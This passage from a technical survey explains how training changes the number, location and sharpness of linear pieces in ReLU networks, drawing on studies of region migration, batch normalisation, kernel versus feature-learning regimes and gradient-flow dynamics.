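The trained network had far fewer pieces than the 44 million or more that a network of this shape can produce, but the task did not need that many. We can fit any labels on 5,000 points in a plane by joining the points into fewer than 10,000 triangles and making the function linear on each one. Memorising the labels perfectly therefore takes at most about twice as many pieces as the network had at the start. The network also had only about 2,250 weights and biases to fit 5,000 labels, which may have limited it before the number of pieces did. A better test would use a function, such as a sawtooth, that a small deep network can compute only with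 far more pieces than it has at the start.

### Pieces gather around the data and then leave

Humayun and colleagues trained networks for much longer. In one example, a network with four layers of 200 neurons learned 1,000 MNIST images over 100,000 training steps. The number of boundaries near the data fell at first and then rose, which matches the dip and recovery that Hanin and Rolnick saw. The rise generally continued until the network fitted its training data. After about 10,000 steps, the number began to fall again. Hanin and Rolnick trained on MNIST for 20 epochs in batches of 128 images, or about 9,400 steps, so their runs may have ended before a second fall, although the two set-ups differ in other ways.

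Exact pictures of two-dimensional slices of the input space showed the boundaries between linear regions gathering near the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the network's answer changes from one class to another. Humayun and colleagues call this region migration. For a network with deliberately large initial weights, they counted the regions in four squares of equal area late in training. The two squares near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while the two away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018.

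During the second fall, the number of boundaries between linear pieces also dropped around random points drawn from the whole range of the data. This would be strange if the boundaries had merely spread out, but they moved toward the decision boundary, which takes up little of the input space, so random points seldom land near it. Estimates at fixed locations can therefore make a network seem simpler everywhere when much of its complexity has moved elsewhere.

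The late fall came with greater resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. A residual network (ResNet18) learning CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, began to resist them after about 10,000 steps, long after it had learned to classify ordinary test images well. By 200,000 steps, its accuracy on adversarial examples was almost as high as on ordinary images. The delay resembles grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data.

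Humayun and colleagues found the rise and second fall in convolutional networks, small transformers, and residual networks, which have skip connections that add a layer's input back to its output. On Imagenette, a harder set of photographs, a residual network reached a very high density of boundaries before the fall. The transformers used a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU, so they have no exact pieces, and the estimate for them measures only how many neurons change sign nearby.

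It makes sense for a classifier to place its bends near the decision boundary, since its output needs to change quickly there and can stay nearly flat elsewhere. Humayun and colleagues say they cannot explain why the bends concentrate there so late in training.

### What delays or prevents the migration

They varied the training set-up in several ways and recorded when the migration occurred:

| Change | Network and data | Migration |
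|---|---|---|
| Width from 20 to 2,000 neurons per layer | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Correctly labelled images from 1,000 to 60,000 | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Batch size from 64 to 512 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Earlier |
| Randomly labelled images from 1,000 to 60,000 | Fully connected, MNIST | Later |

With more random labels, the rise lasts longer and the fall starts later, which fits the idea that boundaries gather around the data while the network is still memorising. The migration came sooner with larger batches, which make each gradient less noisy, so gradient noise doesn't seem to drive it.

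The peak density of linear pieces near training images rose as the network's width grew from 20 to 1,000 neurons, but was lower at 2,000.

The evidence on weight decay is less clear. Humayun and colleagues write in their main text that it can hasten or delay the migration, depending on its strength. In their appendix they describe a more regular effect, with stronger weight decay shortening the rise, lowering the peak, and delaying or removing the second fall. The migration does not require weight decay, because most of their experiments outside MNIST used none.

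Their results for depth also conflict. Deeper networks reached a higher peak in one set of MNIST runs, but in another the peak became less sharp with depth. The initial weights may explain this, since the first set appears to have started from enlarged weights. On CIFAR-10, deeper convolutional networks had higher peaks.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation has a larger effect than any of these. This common technique rescales each neuron's weighted sum using its average and spread over the current batch of examples. In Humayun and colleagues' experiments, it removed the first fall, raised the number of boundaries near the data and weakened the migration. Their convolutional network with batch normalisation did not develop the late resistance to adversarial examples. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet collection of photographs, the number of boundaries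 near test images kept rising throughout training.

The reason lies in where the technique places each boundary. Suppose that a neuron computes w·h + b from its inputs h, and that over the batch the inputs average h̄ and the weighted sum has spread s. Batch normalisation replaces the sum by

γ × (w·h + b − (w·h̄ + b)) / s + β = γ × w·(h − h̄) / s + β

where γ and β are numbers that the network learns. The bias b cancels. The neuron now switches where w·(h − h̄) = −βs/γ. Since β starts at zero, the boundary starts out passing exactly through the centre of the batch, and it can move away only as far as β and γ allow. Random biases place boundaries without reference to the data, but batch normalisation ties them to it.

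Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, derive a lower bound on the number of pieces in a small window at the centre of a batch. With batch normalisation, this bound doesn't depend on the biases. Without it, for any weights, some choice of biases leaves the window as a single piece. In networks trained on synthetic data, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, they found that boundaries between pieces cut through windows around the data more often with batch normalisation.

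They also counted pieces exactly in two dimensions, where most of the extra pieces came from boundaries crossing inside the window. Ten lines make 11 pieces if none of them cross within the window and 56 if every pair crosses there. Boundaries that pass near the same centre are likely to cross nearby.

### Local complexity, flat directions and robustness

Patel and Montúfar link the density of bends to what the layers of a network learn. For each layer they define the local rank, which is the number of independent directions in which the layer's weighted sums can change when the input moves slightly, averaged over the data. If a layer responds to only three directions of change in an image, its local rank is 3, even if it has 200 neurons. They prove that

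local complexity ≤ n × C_bias × C_grad × (√LR₁ + √LR₂ + …)

where n is the number of inputs, LR₁, LR₂ and so on are the local ranks of the layers, and C_bias and C_grad limit the bias density and the slopes, as before. A network that has learned to ignore most directions of change therefore has few bends near the data, provided that its slopes stay bounded.

Patel and Montúfar tested this on a four-layer network that learned to map one Gaussian distribution to another. Local rank and local complexity fell together, suddenly and late in training. On other data sets, local rank changed in a much more complicated way.

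They also compared local complexity with the average steepness of the network's output over the data. Small changes to the input have little effect where the output is nearly flat, so low steepness makes adversarial examples harder to find. Roughly, their second bound implies that steepness is low when local complexity is low, as long as the later layers do not amplify changes too strongly. In a network that learned 1,000 MNIST images from initial weights twice the usual size, both quantities dropped late in training while resistance to adversarial examples grew. This agrees with the finding of Humayun and colleagues, who used a different measure. In other runs, the amplification by later layers also changed, and local complexity and steepness were less closely related. Patel and Montúfar also found that networks trained with stronger weight decay typically ended with lower local complexity.

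In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error to choose actions. According to Patel and Montúfar, Cohan and colleagues (2022) found that the density of pieces in such networks decreased during training, measured along the sequences of situations the network encounters.

### Different losses, different counts

The networks so far learned from labelled examples. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) compares them with self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by giving similar internal representations to two altered versions of the same image. Some self-supervised methods, such as SimCLR and MoCo, also push the representations of different images apart, while others, such as SimSiam and BYOL, do not. All methods used the same main network for a given data set and trained for 100 epochs. The paper counts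 pieces exactly in a plane through three images from different classes.

| Method | MNIST pieces | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST pieces | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 12,817 | 88.0% | 78,178 | 80.1% |
| Contrastive, with labels | 11,349 | 85.6% | 40,988 | 80.7% |
| SimCLR | 4,297 | 83.5% | 8,080 | 75.7% |
| MoCo | 8,731 | 66.4% | 35,996 | 70.9% |
| SimSiam | 3,653 | 79.2% | 10,731 | 75.2% |
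| BYOL | 3,730 | 67.7% | 20,946 | 76.4% |

On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small images of clothing, SimCLR ended with about a tenth as many pieces as the classifier. This corresponds to a factor of about three along a line, since counts in a plane grow like the square of counts along a line. On MNIST, the contrastive method trained with labels more than doubled its pieces within ten epochs, and the number then declined slowly. The self-supervised networks lost pieces early and regained some later.

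Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that self-supervised networks need far fewer pieces to reach comparable accuracy. The table only partly supports this, because the networks with the fewest pieces are also less accurate, and the learning rates differed between methods. At nearly equal accuracy on MNIST, about 83.6%, the contrastive method with labels had 7,200 pieces and SimCLR had 4,297.

A further experiment showed that training can quickly remove most of a network's pieces if a nearly constant output satisfies the loss. SimSiam includes a small extra network that helps prevent collapse, in which the main network gives every image the same representation. Without this extra network, the main network kept only about 5% of its initial pieces after roughly 150 training steps. A steady decline in the spread of its representations, a common warning sign of collapse, began only around step 400.

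### The shape of the pieces

Muthivhi and van Zyl also measured the shapes of the pieces. The average number of edges was between 3.52 and 3.57 for every method on both data sets, but we can't learn anything about training from this average because it can hardly vary. When a straight cut divides a polygon, it splits two edges and adds one new edge to each part, so the two parts together have four more edges than the original. If we start from a square, the average therefore stays exactly four after any number of cuts, unless a cut passes through an existing corner. The measured averages are lower, possibly because the software lost some corners of very small pieces.

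Their measure of elongation compares the width and height of the smallest upright rectangle around each piece. The averages correspond to rectangles about one and a half times as long as they are wide. This measure is also weak, because a thin diagonal sliver fits in a nearly square rectangle and so counts as round. Piece size is more informative. The self-supervised networks had pieces that were on average 2.4 times as large on MNIST and 3.8 times as large on Fashion-MNIST.

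### Networks that start with exponentially many pieces

All these networks started from random weights and so had few pieces at first. In *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2025) instead started with many pieces by stacking versions of the tent map whose peaks can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, not just at ½. Wherever the peaks lie, d layers produce 2ᵈ pieces. The output is the starting line plus or minus a zigzag wave from each layer, with each wave smaller than the one before. If every peak lies at ½, each wave is a quarter of the size of the previous one and the sum approaches a parabola.

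Training has two stages. In the first, gradient descent can change only the positions of the peaks, so the network keeps its 2ᵈ pieces. In the second, gradient descent can change every weight freely.

The test networks had five layers of four neurons and learned simple curves such as x³ from 500 points. Milkert and colleagues trained 30 networks of each type and recorded the lowest mean squared error. To see what these errors imply about the number of pieces, we can compare them with the mean squared error of n straight segments of equal width that join points on x³ between 0 and 1. That error is about 1/(10n⁴).

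| Network | Lowest error for x³ | Equal segments with the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random start | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 8 |
| 32 pieces at the start, all weights free | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ | about 19 |
| 32 pieces at the start and throughout the first stage | 7.9 × 10⁻⁸ | about 34 |

The last row suggests that most of the 32 pieces survived the second stage and helped reduce the error. This is only an indirect estimate, since a network with better-placed kinks could reach the same error with fewer pieces. Milkert and colleagues also argue that the pieces are likely to survive because the first stage ends at a good solution with 2ᵈ pieces, and small enough changes to the weights leave all of them in place.

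About half of the standard networks failed completely because every neuron in some layer was off for all inputs, so no gradient could pass through. The special start also prevented this failure, which accounts for part of the improvement in average error and has nothing to do with the number of pieces.

Accuracy on new data also improved. When the networks learned x³ from only ten points, the best error on points between them fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁶. For x¹¹, the improvement was only about threefold. Milkert and colleagues then replaced the final layers of the image network VGG-16 with many copies of their construction and retrained them on ImageNet, a large classification task. The new version was more accurate early in training, but both versions ended with similar accuracy.

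These experiments do not show that gradient descent preserves exponentially many pieces in general. Thirty-two pieces from 20 neurons is 1.6 per neuron, and the maximum for a network of this shape is 5⁵ = 3,125. In Karner and colleagues' x² experiment, networks that started with thousands of pieces lost them fastest when the arithmetic was noisy.

Milkert and colleagues also offer a reason why ordinary training rarely creates pieces. If a neuron's weighted sum stays well above zero over the whole interval, a very small change to the weights does not produce a kink, so the gradient does not reflect the pieces that a larger change would create. In one of their standard networks, the first two layers added no pieces. By the same argument, the gradient does not favor removing pieces either, and the number of pieces changes as a side effect of changes to the fit.

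### Pieces that hardly bend

The number of pieces doesn't depend on how sharp each bend is. Adding a neuron with an output weight of one millionth to a one-input network can add a piece while leaving the function practically the same. Training could therefore greatly simplify a function by making its bends less sharp, without changing the number of pieces.

The other measures, including the distance to the nearest boundary, also do not depend on how sharply the function bends. The estimate of Humayun and colleagues even includes neurons whose switching has no effect on the output, for example because all the neurons in a later layer are off. Patel and Montúfar exclude neurons cut off from the output in this way, but still count faint and sharp bends equally. They cite Gamba and colleagues (2022), who doubt that the exact number of pieces is the best measure of complexity and propose a more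 robust one. If many neighbouring pieces have almost the same linear function, as some earlier work found, a count of one region per neuron on MNIST may considerably overstate how complicated the trained function is.

### Before-and-after counts and causes

Most of these studies compare the number of pieces at the start of training with the number later on. If a network has about one piece per neuron at both times, training did not add many pieces, but this does not show that gradient descent kept the number low, because other weights that fit the data equally well might produce just as few. One could test this directly by drawing random weights until a network fits the data and then counting its pieces, but this is feasible only for very small networks and data sets.

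Experiments that change one ingredient at a time give better evidence about causes. When Muthivhi and van Zyl removed one part of SimSiam but kept the training method the same, the number of pieces collapsed, so the low count there depends on what the loss rewards. When Milkert and colleagues changed only the starting weights, the best networks reached lower errors than about eight equal segments could achieve. The starting weights therefore affect the final function as well as the initial number of pieces.

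The movement of bends towards the decision boundary is the clearest effect of training, since random weights would not be expected to concentrate them there. However, Humayun and colleagues used only Adam and left plain stochastic gradient descent to future work, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of Adam's per-weight step sizes from that of gradient descent in general.

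## Why kinks barely move when initial weights are large

In *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019) rescaled the starting weights of a network with one input and one hidden layer. This left the network's initial output unchanged, but training then produced a very different fit. The rescaling changes how fast the kinks move, which we can work out for a single neuron.

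### How one neuron moves

A neuron adds v max(0, wx + b) to the output and has its kink at β = −b/w. Only the training examples for which the neuron is on affect its gradient. Let R be the sum of the network's errors (prediction minus target) on those examples, and let S be the sum of the same errors, each multiplied by its input x. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, gradient flow gives

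dv/dt = −(wS + bR)

dw/dt = −vS

db/dt = −vR

It follows that v² changes at the rate −2v(wS + bR), and so does w² + b². Their difference

δ = v² − w² − b²

therefore stays constant throughout training, whatever the data. For example, a neuron that starts with δ = −125 must keep w² + b² at 125 or more. Gradient descent with finite steps conserves δ only approximately.

The speed of the kink follows from β = −b/w by the quotient rule:

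dβ/dt = (v/w) × (R + βS)

The size of the weights enters directly only through the ratio v/w. For positive w, the slope change vw at the kink obeys

d(vw)/dt = −w²(S − βR) − v²S

The first term comes from changes in v, which do not move the kink, and the second from changes in w. The table shows three neurons that contribute the same function, with a slope change of 1 at x = 0.5.

| v | w | b | δ | Factor in the kink's speed, v/w | Factors in the slope change's speed, w² and v² |
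|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | −5 | −124.99 | 0.01 | 100 and 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 99.99 | 100 | 0.01 and 100 |

If all neurons are like the one in the first row, the network corrects its slopes roughly 100 times as fast as it would if they were all like the second, while its kinks move at a hundredth of the speed. The kinks therefore travel only about 1/10,000 as far before the errors vanish. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (Sahs, Pyle and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule. Multiplying w and b by α and dividing v by α leaves the function unchanged, but it divides the kink's initial speed by α² and multiplies the slope's initial rate of change by about α².

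### Overall scale, relative scale and width

Large weights can also keep the kinks nearly still when the two layers are equally large. With v = w = 10, the ratio v/w is 1, so for given errors the kinks move as fast as they do with v = w = 1. But the slope changes respond about 100 times as fast, so the errors disappear before the kinks have moved far. When the kinks barely move and the output weights do most of the fitting, training is in the kernel regime, also called lazy. When the kinks move substantially, it is in the feature-learning regime, which Williams and colleagues call adaptive and others call rich.

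Small weights do not guarantee feature learning, because the relative scale of the layers still matters. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, trained wide ReLU networks with two inputs on data that a narrow ReLU network had generated. With small weights overall but relatively large output weights, the neurons turned towards the directions of the narrow network's neurons. With relatively large hidden weights, they showed no such alignment. (When all weights start small, neurons can also gather in a few directions before much fitting takes place.)

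Linear networks have no ReLU and so no kinks, but they can still learn features. In experiments reported in *From Lazy to Rich* (2024), they did so at every overall weight scale when their layers were balanced. Kunin and colleagues show that fast feature learning in linear networks requires this balance. In ReLU networks, larger output weights can speed up feature learning.

Increasing the width is a third way to reach the kernel regime. With many neurons, each one needs to change only a little, so the kinks tend to move less. Williams and colleagues divide the output of a network with m neurons by a factor that may depend on m. They show that if this factor grows more slowly than m, changes in the output weights dominate as the network gets wider. The common choice of √m therefore leads to the kernel regime, while dividing by m lets the kinks keep moving.

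Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, study the usual setting, in which the input weights start at a size of about 1 and the output weights at about 1/√m. They show that training all the weights and training only the output weights give functions that differ by at most an amount of order 1/√m.

### Smooth functions with many pieces

If only the output weights change, the network is a linear regression on fixed bent lines. Gradient descent that starts from v = 0 then reaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared output weights. This cost favours spreading the bending over many neurons. With input weights of size 1, one neuron that provides a slope change of 1 costs 1, while ten neurons that provide 0.1 each cost only 0.1 together. (The total slope change is 1 in both cases.)

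Suppose that every input weight is 1 or −1 and that the starting kinks have density p(x), so that about m p(x) dx of them lie between x and x + dx. To give the function the second derivative f″(x), their output weights must add up to f″(x) dx. The cheapest way is to give each neuron an equal share, f″(x)/(m p(x)), and the squares then sum to f″(x)² dx/(m p(x)). In the limit of many neurons, training therefore finds the function that fits the data and minimises

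∫ f″(x)² / p(x) dx

If the kinks are spread evenly over the data, p is constant and the solution is a natural cubic spline. This curve follows a cubic polynomial between neighbouring data points, with no jump in slope or curvature where the polynomials meet. Williams and colleagues proved this for suitable uniform starting weights, and Sahs and colleagues independently proved it for evenly spaced kinks. Jin and Montúfar extended the result to training both layers, with an error of order 1/√m. They first subtract a suitable straight line from the targets, because the penalty is zero for straight lines.

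The network approximates this smooth curve with many short straight pieces. A network with 1,000 neurons that fits 21 points in the kernel regime can have up to 1,001 pieces, although 20 segments would fit the points exactly. Gradient descent has only changed how sharply the function bends at each kink, without adding or merging any, so the network keeps roughly the pieces it started with.

Adding neurons can give a network more linear pieces and also make its function smoother. Sahs and colleagues left gaps in the training data and measured roughness there, as the sum of the squared slope changes. Roughness fell as the networks became wider and rose with the variance of the initial weights.

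### Kinks that gather at the data

Training examples can trap the kinks that do move. Consider a neuron with positive v and w, which is active to the right of its kink. Suppose R + βS is negative when the kink is just to the right of a training input x₁, so the kink moves left. When it passes x₁, that example begins to affect the neuron, and R + βS jumps by r₁(1 + x₁²), where r₁ is the error at x₁. If r₁ is positive and large enough, the sum becomes positive and the kink moves right again. The kink now moves towards x₁ from either side, so it sticks there. If v is negative, the directions reverse and the same example repels the kink.

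According to Williams and colleagues, kinks tend to concentrate at inputs where the error is large and has the opposite sign to a weighted average of neighbouring errors. They trained networks of 1,000 neurons on ten points sampled from a square wave. No kink moved when they trained only the output weights. When they trained only the input weights and biases, which corresponds to δ = +∞, the kinks stuck to the sample points and the function approached straight lines between them.

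Sahs and colleagues analyzed the forces on the kinks at a given moment, which does not prove that training always ends with a kink at every data point. The errors change during training, and they saw clusters of kinks form at a point and later move on or split in two. To measure how the final function depends on the starting scale, they trained networks with 1,000 neurons and evenly spaced kinks to fit random heights between −2 and 2 at 21 evenly spaced points and two outer ones. They set the output weights to zero and multiplied the input weights and biases by α before training with Adam. They measured the root-mean-square distance between the trained function and two reference curves through the same points.

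| α | Distance from straight lines between points | Distance from cubic spline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.442 |
| 1 | 0.228 | 0.282 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.158 |
| 10 | 0.157 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.210 | 0.050 |

The network came closest to straight lines at α = 3 and to the cubic spline from α = 10 upwards. At the smallest scales, its kinks had gathered at only some of the data points, so the function was too simple to fit them all.

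Networks in the feature-learning regime can therefore learn functions that need far fewer pieces than the networks have neurons. The exact number of pieces may still be high, because with finite step sizes the kinks in a cluster can jump back and forth across a data point without coinciding, and each kink then adds a piece, however short.

### How the starting kinks decide where the function bends

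In the kernel regime, the density p(x) appears in the denominator of the cost, so bending is expensive where few kinks start. If the input weights vary in size, Jin and Montúfar show that p(x) must be replaced by

ζ(x) = p(x) × (the average of w² over neurons with a kink at x)

A neuron with a larger input weight needs less change in its output weight to produce the same bend. Jin and Montúfar correct an error in the formula that Williams and colleagues gave for this weighting.

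For Gaussian weights and biases with standard deviation 1, ζ(x) is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², so the penalty for bending is 25 times as large at x = 2 as at x = 0. One factor of five comes from the density of kinks, and the other from the tendency of neurons with distant kinks to have small input weights. If the variance of the biases is only 0.1, the ratio rises to about 1,700. Uniform weights between −1 and 1 and uniform biases between −2 and 2 make ζ constant for x between −2 and 2, so the network fits a cubic spline if the data lie in this range. Jin and Montúfar also prove that some choice of starting weights can produce any positive penalty 1/ζ, provided ζ has a finite integral, so one could place more kinks where the target should bend most.

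Sahs and colleagues tested how much the starting positions of kinks matter in networks with 21 neurons. They replaced the standard initialization, which crowds kinks around zero, with one that spreads them uniformly over the data. The average test loss on a sine curve fell from 4.1 to 2.3 over five runs, though results with the standard initialization varied widely. On the parabola x²/2, the change made no clear difference. They also observed that kinks did not move far from where they started.

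Whether the trained function is smooth depends partly on whether the initial function was. The penalty in the kernel regime applies to the difference between the two, so bends in the initial function can survive between data points. Sahs and colleagues started 21-neuron networks from jagged functions with random heights and trained them on 20 points. These networks fitted the training points about as well as networks with standard, nearly flat starts, but their average test loss was much higher on two of the targets. It rose from 3.6 to 151 on a parabola and from 3.6 to 137 on a cubic curve. On a sawtooth target, the jagged start did no harm.

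Training time also affects how much the function bends. According to Jin and Montúfar, the function after t steps approximately minimises the squared errors plus a bending penalty whose weight is proportional to 1/t. Stopping early therefore gives a smoother function that does not quite fit the data.

With several inputs, the bending cost adds up bends across hyperplanes in every direction. If the weight vectors have length 1 and point in uniformly random directions, and the biases are uniform over a range wide enough to cover the data, training adds to the initial function a sum of terms

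λⱼ × (distance from x to training input j)³

plus a linear function, where the λⱼ are numbers that the data determine. The solution has about as many free coefficients as there are training examples, however many neurons the network has.

### When all biases start at zero

Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, studied networks whose biases all start at zero, the default in TensorFlow and Keras at the time. With one input, this gives the most extreme starting distribution, with every kink at x = 0. Fitting a curve then requires moving kinks out to the data, but for a large class of data sets, a wide network almost never moves them that far.

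As long as no kink reaches a training example, four numbers describe the function on the data: a slope and an intercept on each side of zero. Training moves each pair towards the best straight-line fit for the examples on its side. All m output weights help to correct the slopes, so the slope errors shrink at a rate proportional to m. The intercepts depend on the biases, which change much more slowly.

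If the two best-fitting lines pass through the origin, the intercepts need hardly any correction, and the errors that move the kinks fade after a time of order 1/m. The gradient of each hidden bias is proportional to the neuron's output weight, which is of order 1/√m, so the bias changes by at most about 1/m^(3/2). Most input weights are about 1 in size, but the smallest of the m random weights is of order 1/m. Each kink is at −b/w, so the farthest one ends up about 1/√m from the origin, or about 0.01 for 10,000 neurons.

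The theorem requires examples on both sides of zero, with different inputs on each side and none too close to zero. It also requires best-fitting lines that pass through or very near the origin, and a step size of at most a constant divided by m. Then, with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider, no kink reaches an example, however long training lasts.

Their simplest example has six points: (−3, −1), (−2, 2), (−1, −1), (1, 1), (2, −2) and (3, 1). On each side of zero, the best straight line is zero everywhere, which gives a loss of 1, where the loss is half the mean squared error. A network with six neurons can fit all six points exactly, but with high probability gradient descent never gets below a loss of 1, and this becomes more likely as neurons are added. Adding three suitable points to any one-input data set without an example at zero makes it meet the theorem's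 conditions on the data.

More data does not solve the problem either. A learning method is consistent if its error approaches the lowest possible error as the number of examples n grows. Holzmüller and Steinwart let the network grow too, but more slowly than n, so that it could represent the target more and more accurately. They prove that gradient descent is still not consistent if no data lie near zero, the best-fitting lines pass through the origin and the target is not a straight line on each side. The kinks stay crowded in the gap around zero, so the trained function is simple, with one piece over the data on each side, but only because training has failed to fit the target.

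In simulations with 10,000 runs per setting and data drawn from the six points, the share of runs in which a kink reached an example fell roughly in proportion to 1/√m. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of examples at each step, gave similar results. Shifting all the targets up or down breaks the condition on the intercepts. Small shifts had little effect in narrow networks, but in wider ones this share no longer fell in the same way.

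The result carries over to several inputs if all the data lie on a line through the origin. Holzmüller and Steinwart also tested 33 points in the plane, arranged in groups of three along 11 rays from the origin. Kinks reached examples more often than with one input, but less often as the network grew, and the loss often stayed at the lowest value possible with a straight line along each ray. Such data are unusual. Other researchers have proved, under slightly different assumptions about training, that sufficiently wide networks fit their training data if no two examples lie on the same line through the origin.

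Random starting biases avoid this failure by spreading the kinks along the line. A wide enough network can then fit the training data without moving any kink, though it may still predict poorly on new data. Holzmüller and Steinwart leave open whether kinks move far enough when the biases start at random but the network is only moderately wide.

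## How neurons gather in a few directions when initial weights are small

In the feature-learning regime, kinks can move far while a network fits its data, most clearly when every weight starts close to zero. The network's output is then almost zero too, and the neurons can change direction a lot before the loss changes noticeably. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) showed in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* that the neurons turn towards a small number of directions, which depend on the training data and not on the number of neurons. A network with hundreds of neurons can then behave like one with only a few.

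### Neurons turn before they grow

Take a network with one hidden layer. Let w be the vector of a neuron's input weights together with its bias, and let xₖ be the k-th training input with an extra coordinate of 1. The neuron adds v max(0, w·xₖ) to the output on example k. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors and the output is near zero, the error on example k is −yₖ, and the previous section's equations for one neuron become

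dw/dt = v D

dv/dt = w·D

where D is the sum of yₖxₖ over the examples for which the neuron is on. D acts like a force on the neuron. It stays constant as long as the output stays near zero and the neuron does not switch on or off for another example. For other losses, such as the logistic loss, a different number takes the place of yₖ.

The difference between v² and the squared length of w never changes, as the previous section showed. Maennel and colleagues simplify the argument by starting with a difference of zero, so that v always equals |w| or −|w| and keeps its sign. If u = w/|w| is the neuron's direction, the equations become

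du/dt = ±(D − (D·u) u)

d(ln |w|)/dt = ±D·u

with a plus sign for positive v and a minus sign for negative v. The expression in brackets is the part of D at right angles to u, which turns the neuron. Neither right-hand side contains the size of the weights, so a neuron turns just as fast with weights of 10⁻⁶ as with weights of 0.01. But growing from a size of λ to a size of about 1 takes a time proportional to ln(1/λ). If λ is small enough, the neurons therefore finish turning while the output is still close to zero.

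The turning follows the slope of a single function,

G(u) = y₁ max(0, u·x₁) + y₂ max(0, u·x₂) + … = D·u

Neurons with positive output weights turn toward directions where G is higher, and those with negative output weights turn toward directions where it is lower. G also determines how fast neurons grow or shrink. Where G is positive, neurons with positive output weights grow exponentially and those with negative output weights shrink.

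The training examples divide the possible directions into sectors. All neurons in a sector are on for the same examples, so D is constant there. Inside a sector, G can peak only in the direction of D, and only if that direction lies in the sector. Otherwise, a neuron climbing G crosses into the next sector, where D is different. Each sector therefore has at most one peak, and many have none.

### Five points and three kinds of neuron

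Maennel and colleagues trained 200 neurons on the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with the targets 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The points at −1 and 1 have the target 0, so they drop out of G. For a neuron with input weight w₁ and bias b,

G = max(0, b − 2w₁) + max(0, b) + max(0, b + 2w₁)

For neurons that are on at 0 and 2 but off at −2, the force is D = (0, 1) + (2, 1) = (2, 2). A neuron that points in this direction has w₁ = b, so its kink is at −1. It is therefore on at 0 and 2 and off at −2, as assumed, so this direction is a peak. For neurons that are on only at 2, D = (2, 1). A neuron that points in this direction has its kink at −½, so it would also be on at 0, and this sector has no peak.

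Working through all the sectors gives exactly three peaks. If the starting directions are uniformly random, the neurons with positive output weights end up as follows:

| Kind of neuron | Force D | Value of G | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| On at every point, adds a constant | (0, 3) | 3 | 15% |
| Kink at −1, on to the right | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 35% |
| Kink at 1, on to the left | (−2, 2) | 2.83 | 35% |
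| Off at every point, never moves | (0, 0) | 0 | 15% |

About half of the 200 neurons start with positive output weights. Except for those that are off at every point, these neurons collapse into three kinds before any fitting begins. Three quarters of the neurons with negative output weights turn until they are off at every point. The rest gather in the two valleys of G, with kinks exactly at −2 and 2, and their weights shrink because G is positive there.

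In a run with 50 neurons and five points, Maennel and colleagues saw the kinks move to a few positions while the loss stayed roughly constant, and then the loss fell.

The three kinds of neuron cannot fit the data on their own. Each adds a function that bends only upwards, and a sum of such functions cannot pass through 0, 1 and 0 at the inputs −1, 0 and 1. To bend downwards at 0, the network needs neurons with negative output weights, but these become negligible in the limit of vanishing initial weights. When the initial weights are small but nonzero, the first phase is shorter and leaves some small neurons in every sector. Maennel and colleagues point out that such neurons can become important once the errors change. Their trained networks usually fit all five points, with straight lines between neighbouring points and so only three visible kinks.

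The grouping also depends on the units of the input. If we halve the five inputs, the neurons that are on at 0 and 1 but not at −1 have D = (1, 2), which puts the kink at −2, so they also switch on at −1. G's only peak is then the constant.

### Finitely many functions, whatever the width

Maennel and colleagues generalise this picture in a theorem about networks with one hidden layer. The theorem uses small networks, each built by choosing some of the sectors that have a peak (or a valley where G is negative, for negative output weights) and pointing one neuron in the direction of each chosen peak or valley. Gradient flow then trains each small network from vanishing weights. Training data have finitely many sectors, so this gives finitely many functions. By the theorem, for almost every random start, the trained function of a network of any width approaches one of these functions as λ goes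 to zero.

For K inputs on a line, these functions have at most 2K + 1 kinks, so five points allow at most 11, however many neurons the network has. For inputs in higher dimensions, the bound on the number of sectors grows like a power of K, but Maennel and colleagues found far fewer peaks in practice. In one run, they sampled training points from a function with five straight pieces. The kinks of 50 neurons gathered near the turning points of that function, and sampling more points from it would not have required more kinks.

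Each of the finitely many functions also results from adding neurons one at a time and training after each addition, according to a second theorem. Neurons at the highest peak grow fastest, so they arrive first, but the peaks must differ enough in height for the neurons to arrive separately. In the five-point example, the constant kind grows at a rate of 3 and the other two at 2.83. When the constant kind has grown from λ to 1, the others have reached λ^0.057, which is 0.45 for λ = 10⁻⁶. For them to be as small as 0.1, λ would have to be about 10⁻¹⁷.

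The theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer, and they require both the initial weights and the step size to go to zero. Maennel and colleagues call the last part of their argument a "physicist's proof" because it assumes, without full proof, that small changes at the start cause only small changes later. For classification with the logistic loss, neurons need not end up gathered in a few directions after very long training, because the known results about where training converges hold for every initial scale, as Vardi (2022) notes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*.

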